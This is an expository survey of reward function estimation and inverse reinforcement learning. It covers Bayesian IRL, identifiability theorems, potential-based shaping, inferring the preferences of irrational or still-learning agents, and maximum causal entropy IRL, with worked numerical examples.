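# Reward function estimation in unfamiliar environments: how agents and people infer values from feedback before they know the rules

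## What a learner must infer when it knows neither the goal nor the rules

Reward function estimation means working out from evidence which outcomes are good and by how much. A person who starts a video game without instructions does this informally. She presses a key and a block moves. She steers the block onto a red square, a tone sounds, and a number in the corner drops from 12 to 11. The drop could mean that she was penalised, that she has one fewer move left, or that she is closer to a goal of zero, or it could have nothing to do with the square.

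A machine usually starts with less knowledge than a person would in the same position. The textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* describes a small game in which the learner at first knows only that there are 250 states and 4 actions. Visiting a certain place in the game repairs damage, but the learner has no concept of damage. The visits seem useless until it happens to discover that being damaged is bad and that a visit repairs the damage.

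Both learners lack three pieces of knowledge:

- The *reward function* is a rule that assigns to each state or action a number for how good it is in itself.
- The *dynamics* are how the environment responds to each action, "the rules" in the everyday sense.
- The *feedback model* is the learner's assumption about how a signal, a choice or a demonstration depends on the reward function. A player who takes the falling number for a penalty has adopted a feedback model, perhaps without noticing.

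An *unfamiliar environment* is a setting whose reward function, dynamics or feedback signals the learner does not know at the start. Much of the research holds some of these fixed in order to learn the rest. Parr (2024) draws the usual contrast in the course slides *Learning From Observing Behavior*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to act from rewards it can observe in a domain it does not know, whereas an agent that learns by watching others typically does not know the reward but may know the dynamics. Researchers can also use a known reward to infer what people believe about the dynamics. Rawat and Rust (2026), in the survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a study of professional tennis players in which the reward was 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. The researchers could therefore use the players' serves to infer how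 the players believed the direction of a serve changes the chance of winning. The video game player faces a harder case, in which everything is unknown at once.

### Rewards and values

The standard formal setting is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, dynamics T, a reward function R and a discount factor γ. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. R(s) is the reward for being in state s; some researchers also let the reward depend on the action and write R(s, a). The discount factor is at least 0 and less than 1, and a reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γ^k. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

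A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The *value function* V gives the total discounted reward expected from a state onward. For an agent that acts as well as possible, two equations define it:

Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) V(s′)

V(s) = max_a Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards, the sum Σ runs over every state s′ that could come next, and V(s) is the Q of the best available action. Value therefore depends on the reward function and on the dynamics together. (*Evaluation function* is the general term for whatever a learner uses to judge outcomes, whether a reward function or a value function.)

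The difference between a reward function and a value function matters when the dynamics change. Suppose a treasure gives a reward of 10 and ends the game, every other state gives 0, and γ is 0.9. At a fork, a traveller can step onto a bridge, which is one step from the treasure, or onto a road, which is two steps from it. The bridge has value 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the road 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, so the best policy takes the bridge. Then the far end of the bridge collapses, and anyone who steps onto it is stuck there for good. The reward function has not changed, but the value of the bridge is now 0. A traveller who kept only the old value function still takes the bridge and gets nothing, while one who kept the reward function and knows about the collapse recomputes the values and takes the road.

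Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) observe in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a copied policy stays tied to the dynamics in which the expert acted, while a reward can in principle carry over to new ones. Even a different level of noise in the transitions is likely to make a learned policy unusable, according to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). This is a large part of the case for estimating rewards instead of copying an expert. Economists estimate preferences for the same reason. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and the rate has varied so little that past data are almost no help in predicting the effects of a lower one. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then computed what the same people would do under other rates. Their model predicts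 that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher fuel tax would leave most citizens better off, raise revenue and cut emissions. This simulated result depends on how accurate the estimated preferences are.

Those estimates are unreliable because an observer who sees the traveller step onto the intact bridge cannot tell whether she wants the treasure or likes bridges. Larian, Lin and Wu (2026) make the general point in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* that demonstrations in one environment mix information about the reward with the structure of that environment, and that the rewards a learner extracts from them frequently fail in other environments.

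### What a learner can conclude from feedback

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposes one scheme for interpreting many kinds of feedback. It treats feedback as a person's choice from a set of options, even though she often doesn't think of it as a choice. To learn from that choice, a robot has to know what else she could have chosen and translate each option into robot behaviour whose reward it can assess, a step called *grounding*. The running example is a robot that has to reach a goal in a room with a rug, where the main kinds of feedback differ considerably in how much they reveal about the reward.

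- In a demonstration, the person performs the task herself. The options are all the paths she might have taken, so the learner concludes that her path is at least as good as every other. If she walks around the rug to the goal, she rules out reward functions on which the rug is good, on which dirtying it is good, and on which the goal is bad.
- In a comparison, she sees two paths and picks one. The learner gets a single inequality: the reward of the chosen path is at least that of the rejected one. If both paths end at the goal, it learns nothing about the goal.
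- A score is a number, or just a plus or minus, for what the learner did. The obvious reading is that the number is the reward. Jeon and colleagues point to experiments in which people rewarded and punished relative to their expectations, so a minus may mean "worse than I thought you would do", and the learner then has to estimate what the person expected.
- In a correction, she pushes the robot's arm off its course. The learner works out the smooth path that the push implies and treats it as better than the paths that other pushes would have produced. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) adds the timing: the moment at which she steps in is evidence about the robot's behaviour just before it. How to turn that stretch into comparisons is less obvious than for the correction itself, and the paper tests alternative hypotheses.
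- An unlabelled signal is something like the tone in the video game. The learner does not know the grounding, so the tone fits praise and blame equally well. It becomes evidence about the reward only as the learner works out what the signal means.

People also provide evidence without intending to. Someone who switches a robot off has chosen to stop it rather than let it continue, which suggests that what the robot was about to do has a low reward. An untrodden carpet beside a worn path suggests that the residents want the carpet kept clean.

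If the learner can attach a probability to each of these choices, it can combine them by multiplying the probabilities, provided that each piece of feedback is independent of the others once the reward function is fixed. *MAVRL* (2026) takes this approach, treating every kind of feedback as a noisy observation of one hidden reward function. A designer who instead trains a separate reward model for each kind must then reconcile their scales, and one who converts everything into comparisons loses information. The timing of each kind of feedback also matters. In the environments that Jeon and colleagues simulated, demonstrations were the best thing to request early on, when the robot knew little, and comparisons became better later, for fine-tuning.

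### The problem as Russell, and Ng and Russell, stated it

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, set out the problem in 1998. The learner has measurements of an agent's behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of the agent's sensory inputs, and a model of the environment. From these, it must determine the reward function that the agent is optimising.

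In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) formalised this problem for Markov decision processes as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Two of their three algorithms assume that the learner knows the agent's whole policy, and the third uses a finite set of observed trajectories. In all three cases, they found that a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal, a problem they call degeneracy. To choose among these functions, they used heuristics that favour rewards under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible.

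Both statements assume that the learner already has a lot of information. Russell's list includes a model of the environment, so the learner doesn't have to infer the dynamics. The word "optimal" in the later version gives the learner a strict feedback model. A learner in an unfamiliar environment may have neither model.

### The Bayesian form

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), argued that behaviour usually holds too little information to support a single answer, and that a learner should keep a probability distribution over reward functions instead. Their method, in slightly simplified notation, is

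P(R | D) ∝ P(R) × ∏_i P(a_i | s_i, R)

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_a′ exp(β Q(s, a′))

D is the data, a list of observed states s_i and the actions a_i that the demonstrator took in them. P(R) is the *prior*, the probability the learner gave each reward function before it saw any data from the new setting. P(R | D) is the *posterior*, the probability after it saw the data. The sign ∏ means the learner multiplies the probabilities of all the observed actions. The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; to get actual probabilities, the learner divides by the total over all reward functions.

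The second line is the feedback model, which describes a *Boltzmann-rational* demonstrator. She chooses better actions more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their scaled value. Q(s, a) is the value defined above, computed for the candidate reward function R. The sum in the denominator runs over every action a′ available in that state, so the probabilities add up to 1. The number β scales the values and sets how reliable she is. If she has two actions whose values differ by 1, she picks between them at random at β = 0, takes the better one about 73% of the time at β = 1, and takes it more than 99% of the time at β = 5.

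Researchers use this same formula but interpret it differently. In economics, as Rawat and Rust explain, the person always takes the action that is best for her, and her choices look random only because the observer cannot see everything that affects them. In IRL, the policy itself is random. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula for someone who settles for a nearly optimal result.

Ramachandran and Amir allow the demonstrator to make mistakes, but they assume that she is trying to maximise her reward, that she is not exploring, and that her policy is fixed. A person new to a game breaks the last two assumptions whenever she presses a key just to see what happens. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that even previous work on imperfect demonstrators assumed that their policies were fixed.

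A method for inferring rewards can depend on a prior that nobody stated. Ramachandran and Amir prove that, when the expert's policy is optimal and fully specified, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns exactly the most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior, which assumes that most states have rewards close to zero. In this case, the algorithm's rule for breaking ties between reward functions is equivalent to an assumption about what rewards are usually like.

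If the dynamics are unknown as well, the learner has to judge rewards and dynamics together:

P(R, T | D) ∝ P(R, T) × ∏_i P(a_i | s_i, R, T)

To get a belief about R alone, the learner adds up the probabilities for each R over every candidate T. The demonstrator's actions reflect the T the demonstrator believed in, which may not be the true one. Economists often assume that the two are the same, an assumption they call rational expectations.

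### A passer-by and two cafés

A small example shows how uncertainty about the dynamics makes preferences harder to infer. An observer watches a woman walk past a near café and go into a far one. Beforehand, the observer assigned a probability of 0.3 to her preferring the far café and 0.7 to her preferring the near one. She has a 0.9 probability of going to whichever café she prefers.

Suppose first that the observer knows the near café is open. What the observer saw then has probability 0.9 if she prefers the far café and 0.1 if she prefers the near one. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 and 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, so the posterior probability that she prefers the far café is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 0.79.

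Now suppose there is a 0.2 chance that the near café is closed, that she would know if it were, and that she would then go to the far one with probability 0.9, whichever she prefers. If she prefers the far café, the probability of the walk is still 0.9. If she prefers the near café, it rises to 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26. The weights are now 0.27 and 0.7 × 0.26 = 0.182, so the posterior probability that she prefers the far café falls to 0.27 / 0.452, or about 0.60. The walk is now also evidence about the dynamics, and raises the probability that the near café is closed from 0.2 to about 0.40.

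More observation may not fix this. If she makes the same walk on a second day, an observer who knows the café is open moves to 0.97, but one who suspects it may have closed for good moves only to 0.67. However many more such walks she makes, the second observer's figure never gets past about 0.68, so checking whether the café is open would help more than watching her for a year.

The other assumptions matter about as much. With a prior of 0.5 instead of 0.3, the observer who is unsure about the café ends at 0.78 after one walk, almost level with the better-informed observer who started from 0.3. An observer who overestimates how reliably she follows her preference will be overconfident. If she follows it only 60% of the time, the walk should raise the probability from 0.3 to just 0.39, even if the observer knows the café is open.

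Researchers have studied this problem with several kinds of evidence. Theorems establish what a learner can infer even from unlimited behaviour, under assumptions that real demonstrators may not meet. In simulations, the experimenter knows the true reward function and can measure how close an algorithm comes to it. Experiments with human teachers test whether the methods still work with feedback from real people. Laboratory studies examine how people themselves infer goals and rewards, and other studies compare people and machines on the same unfamiliar games, some of them without instructions. Researchers have also observed trained systems whose learned reward failed in a new setting. The recurring questions are how much prior knowledge contributes to learning and how much of the gap between people and machines remains after the results of 2026.

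## Mathematical results on what behaviour can reveal about rewards

A learner may be unable to work out someone's reward function even if it knows exactly how she acts in every state. A reward function is *identifiable* if a learner could recover it from unlimited data, apart from differences that do not matter for the purpose. Adding the same constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, is usually harmless because neither changes the best behaviour in a process that never ends.

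### Why one policy fits many reward functions

The simplest reward function that fits any observed behaviour is zero everywhere. Every policy then earns nothing, so every policy is optimal. Another gives a reward of 1 when the demonstrator takes her usual action in a state and 0 when she takes any other, so her usual behaviour earns the maximum at every step.

A learner might dismiss both of these as implausible. It is harder to dismiss the reward functions that come from *potential shaping*, a change to the reward function that leaves the best behaviour unchanged under given dynamics. Designers often add extra rewards to guide an agent towards its goal, and the additions sometimes backfire. If an agent earns a bonus for each step towards the goal and pays nothing for stepping away, it can do well by walking back and forth. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada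 and Russell worked out which additions are safe. The designer picks any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential. For every move from a state s to a state s′, the designer then adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward. Over a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted additions come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel. The remaining term depends only on the starting state, which the agent cannot change. All policies gain or lose the same amount from a given starting state, so the best one stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling, any other addition may change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment.

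A potential works much like a prior guess about which states are valuable. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that an agent given these extra rewards makes the same updates as one that gets none but uses the potential to set its initial Q estimates.

Potential-based shaping is convenient for a designer but a problem for someone trying to infer rewards, as a small example shows. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9. In state s, action a gives a reward of 1 and leads to x, while action b gives 0 and leads to y. The agent can never leave x or y, and every reward there is 0. Add a potential of 10 at y and 0 elsewhere. This raises the reward for action b by 0.9 × 10 = 9, but changes the reward for each later step in y by 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1. With discounting, those later changes total −10 from the time the agent reaches y. Action b is therefore worth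 9 + 0.9 × (−10) = 0, the same as before.

| | True reward | Altered reward |
|---|---|---|
| Action a in s pays | 1 | 1 |
| Action b in s pays | 0 | 9 |
| Each step in x pays | 0 | 0 |
| Each step in y pays | 0 | −1 |
| Total value of a | 1 | 1 |
| Total value of b when it leads to y | 0 | 0 |
| Total value of b when it leads to x | 0 | 9 |

As long as b leads to y, both reward functions favour a by 1 to 0, so no amount of observation can distinguish them. If the dynamics change so that b leads to x, the best action is still a, but a learner that plans with the altered reward picks b, because it expects 9 from b and only 1 from a. Under the old dynamics, a penalty in y offset the extra reward for choosing b, but the agent no longer reaches y.

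The mistake arises only if the learner assigns rewards to state-action pairs. If it assigned them to whole transitions, it could record 9 for going from s to y by action b and 0 for going from s to x by the same action, and the altered reward would be harmless in the new environment too. But a learner that has only watched the original environment has never seen b lead to x, so it has no evidence about the reward for that transition.

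### How much freedom remains

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, described every reward function that fits a given policy. Their demonstrator maximises her reward plus a bonus for varying her actions, an assumption called entropy regularisation, and this makes her Boltzmann-rational. If π(a | s) is the probability that she takes action a in state s, then

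Q(s, a) = V(s) + (1/β) log π(a | s)

where V(s) now includes the bonus. Her choices reveal how much better one action is than another in the same state, but nothing about V(s), the overall level. Since Q is the reward now plus the discounted value of what follows, rearranging gives

R(s, a) = V(s) + (1/β) log π(a | s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) V(s′)

Cao and colleagues prove that the learner can replace V with any numbers, one for each state, and the resulting reward function will produce exactly the observed policy. In the example above, the three states and two actions give six unknown rewards. The policy supplies only three independent probabilities, so three numbers remain free. The learner can't tell whether the demonstrator takes an action for its immediate reward or for where it leads.

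An algorithm that returns a single answer has to set these numbers. According to Cao and colleagues, maximum-entropy IRL, a widely used family of methods, in effect assumes that V is the same in every state. This strong, unstated prior treats the demonstrator as someone who cares only about her immediate reward.

### Watching under different dynamics or discount rates

If the learner watches two people with the same reward function who face different dynamics or discount the future at different rates, it gets two equations for each reward. Cao and colleagues prove that this is enough to recover the reward function up to a constant, provided the two situations differ sufficiently.

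In the example, suppose that β = 1 and that the learner also watches the demonstrator in a second environment, where b is rerouted to x. The demonstrator still takes a about 73% of the time under the true reward, but would take b more than 99.9% of the time under the altered reward, so the learner can quickly rule out the altered reward.

It still leaves some rewards undetermined, though. Nobody returns to s in either environment, so lowering the rewards for a and b by 5 each would change nothing that the learner sees. The change would matter in a third environment with a way back from x to s, because someone who gets 1 at s would want to return there, while someone who gets −4 would mostly stay away.

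Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned "differ sufficiently" into a test that a computer can run. For each action a, they write the row of blocks

[ I − γ₁T₁ₐ , I − γ₂T₂ₐ ]

and stack the rows into one large matrix. T₁ₐ and T₂ₐ are tables of the transition probabilities for that action in the two environments, γ₁ and γ₂ are the discount factors, and I is the identity matrix. The *rank* of the matrix is the number of rows that are independent of one another, or in effect the number of separate facts the two policies provide about the unknown values. With n states there are 2n unknown values, and the reward function is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2n − 1. In the example the rank is 4 and the test requires 5, which leaves the one freedom just described.

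Rolland and colleagues found that the condition is often easy to meet. It held for all 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions. It also held on a grid of 100 squares, both when the environments differed only in how often a move failed to go as intended and when they differed only in their discount factors.

One environment can be enough if the learner knows more about the form of the reward. If it knows that the reward depends only on the state, a single demonstrator may suffice, under the same condition that Rolland and colleagues give for two demonstrators who differ only in their discount factors. A deadline can also help, because someone on her last move has nothing to plan for except any final payoff, so her choices reveal her immediate rewards. Cao and colleagues extend a result by Kim and colleagues to show that a learner who knows the deadline and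 the final payoff can identify a reward that does not change over time. If the dynamics are deterministic, and the demonstrator can stay where she starts and reach every other state within d moves, a deadline of at least d + 1 moves is long enough. The learner has to watch her many times, because each attempt ends at the deadline.

### When part of the reward stays hidden

Some parts of a reward function remain hidden no matter how many environments the learner watches. Rolland and colleagues prove this for environments with an *exogenous variable*, such as the weather, which changes regardless of what anyone does. A farmer who loves sunshine and a farmer who is indifferent to it will tend their fields the same way if they care equally about the harvest, because neither can make the sun come out.

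A learner that only has to predict behaviour may not need the hidden part of the reward. Rolland and colleagues give a second rank test that checks whether every reward function that fits the observed environments also produces the best policy in a particular new one. They tried it on a grid where wind pushes the agent and each expert faces a different mix of wind directions. The reward was never identifiable, but after four experts, a fifth added no new information, and the recovered reward produced the optimal policy under winds the learner had not seen.

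Rolland and colleagues also tested a standard economic model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates at random. They observed the firm's policy at two levels of volatility, 0.02 and 0.04. The rank was 552, far below the 799 needed for identifiability. But a third environment, with a volatility of 0.6, passed the second test, so the learner could predict what the firm would do there without knowing its reward function. When they specified that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, the learner recovered the three weights exactly. The learner had the experts' exact policies in all these tests, so the results do not show how well the method works with a limited number of observations.

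The choice of environment can matter more than the amount of feedback. Larian and colleagues prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous for another. The ambiguity depends on how the available paths differ. If every route to the exit crosses the same number of grey squares, no demonstration or comparison will show whether grey squares are good or bad. In one example, two grids have the same kinds of squares and differ only in layout. Teaching in one grid recovers a reward that works in both, but teaching in the other leaves an ambiguity that can cause failures in the first. Larian and colleagues conclude that a teacher should first choose which environments to use, and then which feedback to give in each.

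Since experts' time is expensive, Villin and colleagues let the learner choose the dynamics under which experts give demonstrations. It first cycles through all the available dynamics to get a reasonable estimate of the reward, then requests demonstrations under dynamics that will reduce its uncertainty. They prove a bound on how many demonstrations it needs to learn a reward that transfers to any dynamics, and the bound's rate doesn't depend on how many dynamics are available. The method also needed far fewer demonstrations in their experiments.

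A learner may not be able to choose its environments. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) considers an agent that acts for the same person in one task after another, such as fetching coffee and then driving to work. For each task, the agent proposes the policy it thinks she would follow. If the proposal is worse than what she would have done, she is surprised and demonstrates the right behaviour. The agent aims to surprise her as few times as possible, which it can do without knowing her full reward function. The set-up relies on her to notice every bad proposal and then demonstrate the optimal policy. Cao and colleagues note that this line of work identifies rewards that depend only on the state, up to a constant and a scale, if the environments are well chosen. The scale stays unknown because the demonstrator always acts optimally, so her choices don't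 show how strongly she prefers one action to another.

### How the ambiguity depends on the type of feedback

A learner can also reduce the ambiguity by asking the demonstrator for a preference instead of a demonstration. In the example with x and y, suppose it asks whether she would rather stay for ever in x or in y. Under the true reward both are worth 0, so she is indifferent, but under the altered reward y is worth −10, so she would choose x. Her indifference therefore rules out the altered reward without any change in the dynamics. Comparing two endless paths that both start at s would not help, because a potential shifts both totals by the same amount.

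In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) characterise which reward functions remain indistinguishable even with infinite data. They do this for several kinds of data, including demonstrations and comparisons of trajectories, and then examine which of the remaining differences matter for how the learner will use the reward. For example, demonstrations that leave a potential undetermined may be good enough for planning in the same environment but useless in one where the same action leads somewhere else.

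### Separating what a person wants from the mistakes she makes

These positive results assume that the learner knows how the demonstrator turns her rewards into actions. Rolland and colleagues show that their results also hold for other bonuses of the same general mathematical type as the entropy bonus, but they leave open whether any such bonus describes real people well.

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine what happens without this assumption. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into a policy and includes all her biases and errors. The learner sees only the policy and has to infer both the reward function and the planner.

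"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward function. The proof simply chooses a planner that ignores the reward and always returns the observed policy. For example, a woman who walks past a near café to a far one may like the far café and plan well. She may dislike it and reliably do the opposite of what would serve her. Or she may not care about cafés and go there from habit. Watching her in more environments does not show which explanation is right, because each of these planners can be extended to match whatever she does next.

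The ambiguity can lead a learner acting on her behalf to follow a poor policy. *Regret* is the difference between the value of the best policy and the value of the policy the learner follows. Mindermann and Armstrong draw on a result by Everitt and colleagues that every policy has at least half of the largest possible regret under some reward function. Every reward function R has a negative, −R, and a policy's regret under R plus its regret under −R always equals the gap in value between the best and worst policies under R. One of the two regrets must therefore be at least half of that gap.

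#### Why simplicity does not solve the problem

A scientist with several explanations for the same data would normally prefer the simplest, so it is tempting to give simpler pairs of planner and reward function a higher prior probability. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that explains the policy contains enough information to generate it, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But three absurd pairs come very close to this minimum:

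- a planner that ignores rewards, together with a reward function that is zero everywhere;
- a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward, together with a reward function that pays 1 for whatever the person does;
- a planner that always takes the lowest immediate reward, together with a reward function that pays −1 for whatever the person does.

Each needs only the policy and a few extra lines of code. Even when a sensible planner and reward function explain the policy, one can explain it equally well by reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives. This new pair is only slightly longer, so simplicity gives a learner almost no reason to choose the person's actual reward function over its exact opposite.

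A simplicity prior favours the absurd pairs over the sensible one only if the sensible one is substantially more complex. Mindermann and Armstrong's argument for this remaining step is plausible, but they rightly call it a conjecture. They point to anchoring, a bias in which irrelevant numbers affect people's judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods. A full account of a person's planner would have to specify how strong this effect is in each case, including why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Mindermann and Armstrong add that people from different cultures disagree about which behaviour is rational, and that even one person's judgement can change with the order of the questions. A sensible explanation would therefore have to contain information that is not in the behaviour. The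 results also depend on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible pair has the shortest program.

#### Whether modest assumptions are enough

People infer each other's preferences and often reach the same conclusions. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude from this that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observing behaviour. They hope that a learner given a few such assumptions could infer the rest from enough data.

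The café example suggests how little the learner may need to assume in simple cases. Suppose it knows that the near café is open and gives a probability of 0.3 to the woman preferring the far one. If it considers a perverse planner, who goes to the café she likes less 90% of the time, as likely as a sensible one, that probability stays at 0.3 after she walks to the far café. If it thinks there is only a 1% chance that she is a perverse planner, the walk raises the probability that she prefers the far café to 0.78, almost the same as the 0.79 it would reach by ruling out perversity. However many times she repeats the walk, the probability never exceeds about 0.98, because a perverse planner who prefers the near café is as likely to repeat it as a sensible planner who prefers the far one.

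Ordinary mistakes are harder to deal with than outright perversity. If the woman passes the near café every day because she wrongly believes it is closed, a learner that assumes she is sensible will become more and more confident that she dislikes it. The review *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science* (Langley, Cirstea and colleagues, 2022) describes two responses. Shah and colleagues have the learner estimate the demonstrator's biases along with her rewards. Reddy and colleagues use tasks with known rewards to learn what she believes about the dynamics, and then infer her reward in a new task. Both need extra information or assumptions, such as tasks with known rewards or a planner that starts out close to Boltzmann-rational. Langley and colleagues also suggest that neuroscience could supply some of the missing assumptions.

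Another option is to trust some kinds of behaviour more than others. In the discussion under the essay *What is ambitious value learning?*, a commenter proposes that an AI should first learn how people want their lives to go while they work out what they value. The essay's author replies that this amounts to assuming people can be wrong about everything except how they want their lives to go. He thinks the assumption is better than most and could work, but says it could also be false, since people may ask for autonomy when they would be better off with some persuasion. The commenter agrees that he is almost certainly mistaken about how he wants his own life to go.

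I find the theorem most convincing as an argument against learning preferences from behaviour alone.

It does not establish how much a learner has to assume, which probably differs between choosing a café and choosing a career.

### The cost of learning when the dynamics are unknown

The theorems on different environments assume the dynamics are known. Cao and colleagues point out that if the demonstrator keeps returning to every state and tries every action there, the learner can estimate both her policy and the dynamics by counting her actions and their outcomes. But if she avoids an action, such as climbing a staircase, the learner gets no data from her about where it leads.

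Errors in the estimated dynamics can also make an ambiguous reward look identifiable, because a tiny change in a matrix can change its rank. Rolland and colleagues therefore require a safety margin. With four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, what they call the second-smallest eigenvalue of the estimated matrix must exceed about 2.5 times the error in the dynamics. They show that the sample size needed grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes about four times as much data. For 100 states, four actions, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, their worst-case bound is about 4.5 million samples, though a learner may need far fewer.

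Collecting the data is easiest in a simulator, where the learner can try any action in any state. Outside a simulator, it has to reach a state before it can try actions there, and it cannot tell which states are worth visiting until it knows the reward. In *reward-free exploration*, the learner explores thoroughly enough to plan well for any reward function it might later adopt. In active exploration for IRL, it concentrates on the states and actions that would most reduce its uncertainty about the reward. Reward-free exploration prepares the learner for more possible goals, but active exploration can save effort if the demonstrations have already ruled out most of them. Other algorithms estimate the rewards and the dynamics together.

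### Watching someone who is still learning

The demonstrator may be new to the environment too. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers a person who receives rewards and improves with experience, and a predictor that sees only her actions. A film service is in the predictor's position when it recommends films to someone who is still discovering what she likes.

The results depend on how the learner learns. Suppose first that the predictor knows only that she is a *no-regret* learner, meaning that her average shortfall from the best she could have done shrinks to zero over time. The predictor can then find her best action simply by assuming that whatever she did last time is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and there is only one state, the total loss from following these guesses is at most 1 more than the bound on her own total shortfall.

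However, the predictor cannot in general learn how much she values the other actions. Someone who watches only thrillers may dislike everything else, or she may enjoy all films equally and have no reason to switch. Her behaviour is identical in both cases, and she has no regret in either, so no method can guarantee that its average error about her reward function will shrink to zero.

The predictor can do better if she is Boltzmann-rational with respect to her current estimates, and those estimates approach the truth. She still chooses worse actions occasionally, and how often she does so shows how much worse they are. To estimate the rewards, the predictor takes the logarithm of how often she has chosen each action so far and divides by β. Suppose β = 1 and one film genre is truly better than another by 1. She chooses evenly between them for her first 100 films, then picks the better one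 73% of the time. Her early choices distort the estimate less as the data accumulate. If her choices match these proportions exactly, the predictor estimates a difference of 0 after 100 films, 0.89 after 1,000 and 0.99 after 10,000.

The guarantee holds only after she has tried every action, and it is weaker when she rarely chooses some of them. The predictor also has to know β. The paper acknowledges that the model describes limited human reasoning poorly, since a person would need to know the values perfectly to make mistakes in exactly these proportions. It conjectures, but does not prove, that a predictor can match her choice probabilities at the expected rate.

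With more than one state, the predictor estimates Q rather than the reward function, and the proof fixes the sum of the Q-values in each state in advance. That sum sets the overall level of the Q-values, which Cao and colleagues showed behaviour does not determine. The predictor can therefore learn how much better one action is than another in each state she visits often enough, but it would need more evidence to work out what she would want if the dynamics changed.

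## Simulated experiments that estimate rewards and dynamics together

Simulations can show how well an algorithm performs with only fifty demonstrations, which a theorem about unlimited data cannot. However, the simulated demonstrator is usually a program that tends to choose its actions by the same formula the learner assumes. Success therefore shows that the algorithm can recover the hidden rewards and dynamics when the demonstrator follows that formula, but it is no evidence that people follow it.

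### Maximum entropy IRL

Many of the methods below build on an algorithm that Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) presented in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The learner describes each state or action by a few *features*, such as the type of road and the number of lanes, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

R(s, a) = θ₁f₁(s, a) + θ₂f₂(s, a) + …

The algorithm then looks for weights θ under which the predicted behaviour has the same average features as the demonstrations. Many patterns of behaviour would match those averages, so it chooses the most random one (the one with the highest entropy) to avoid adding preferences that the demonstrations do not support.

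The 2008 version handles uncertain outcomes only approximately. A later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, handles them properly and works like this:

1. Guess the weights, for example by setting them all to zero.
2. Solve for the policy. Starting from arbitrary values, apply the two equations Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) V(s′) and V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s, a) until the numbers settle. The probability of action a in state s is then exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), which makes the predicted demonstrator Boltzmann-rational with β = 1.
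3. Work out how often this policy would visit each state, and from that the average features it would produce.
4. Compare these with the features in the demonstrations. Raise the weight of any feature that the demonstrator produced more often than predicted, and lower the weight of any that she produced less often.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the gap has closed.

Suppose 100 visitors with the same reward function each drive through a town once. At a junction, 70 turn towards the motorway and 30 stay on local roads. Let w be the extra reward for travelling by motorway, and assume the turn always leads there. With w = 0, the algorithm predicts that 50% will take the motorway, which is 20 percentage points too low. If it adds twice the gap to w each round, w rises to 0.4 and the prediction to 60%, then to 0.6 and 65%, and w finally settles at about 0.85.

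Steps 2 and 3 both use the dynamics T. Suppose the slip road is closed half the time, and a driver who finds it closed returns to the local roads without penalty. If the visitors know this, the turn is worth only w/2 more than staying, so w must be about 1.69 for 70 of them to make it. A learner that assumes the road is always open would underestimate their liking for motorways by half. But if the visitors don't know about the closures, they choose as if the road were always open, and the estimate of 0.85 is correct. The learner therefore needs the dynamics the visitors believed in to explain their choices, and the true dynamics as well to predict where they end up.

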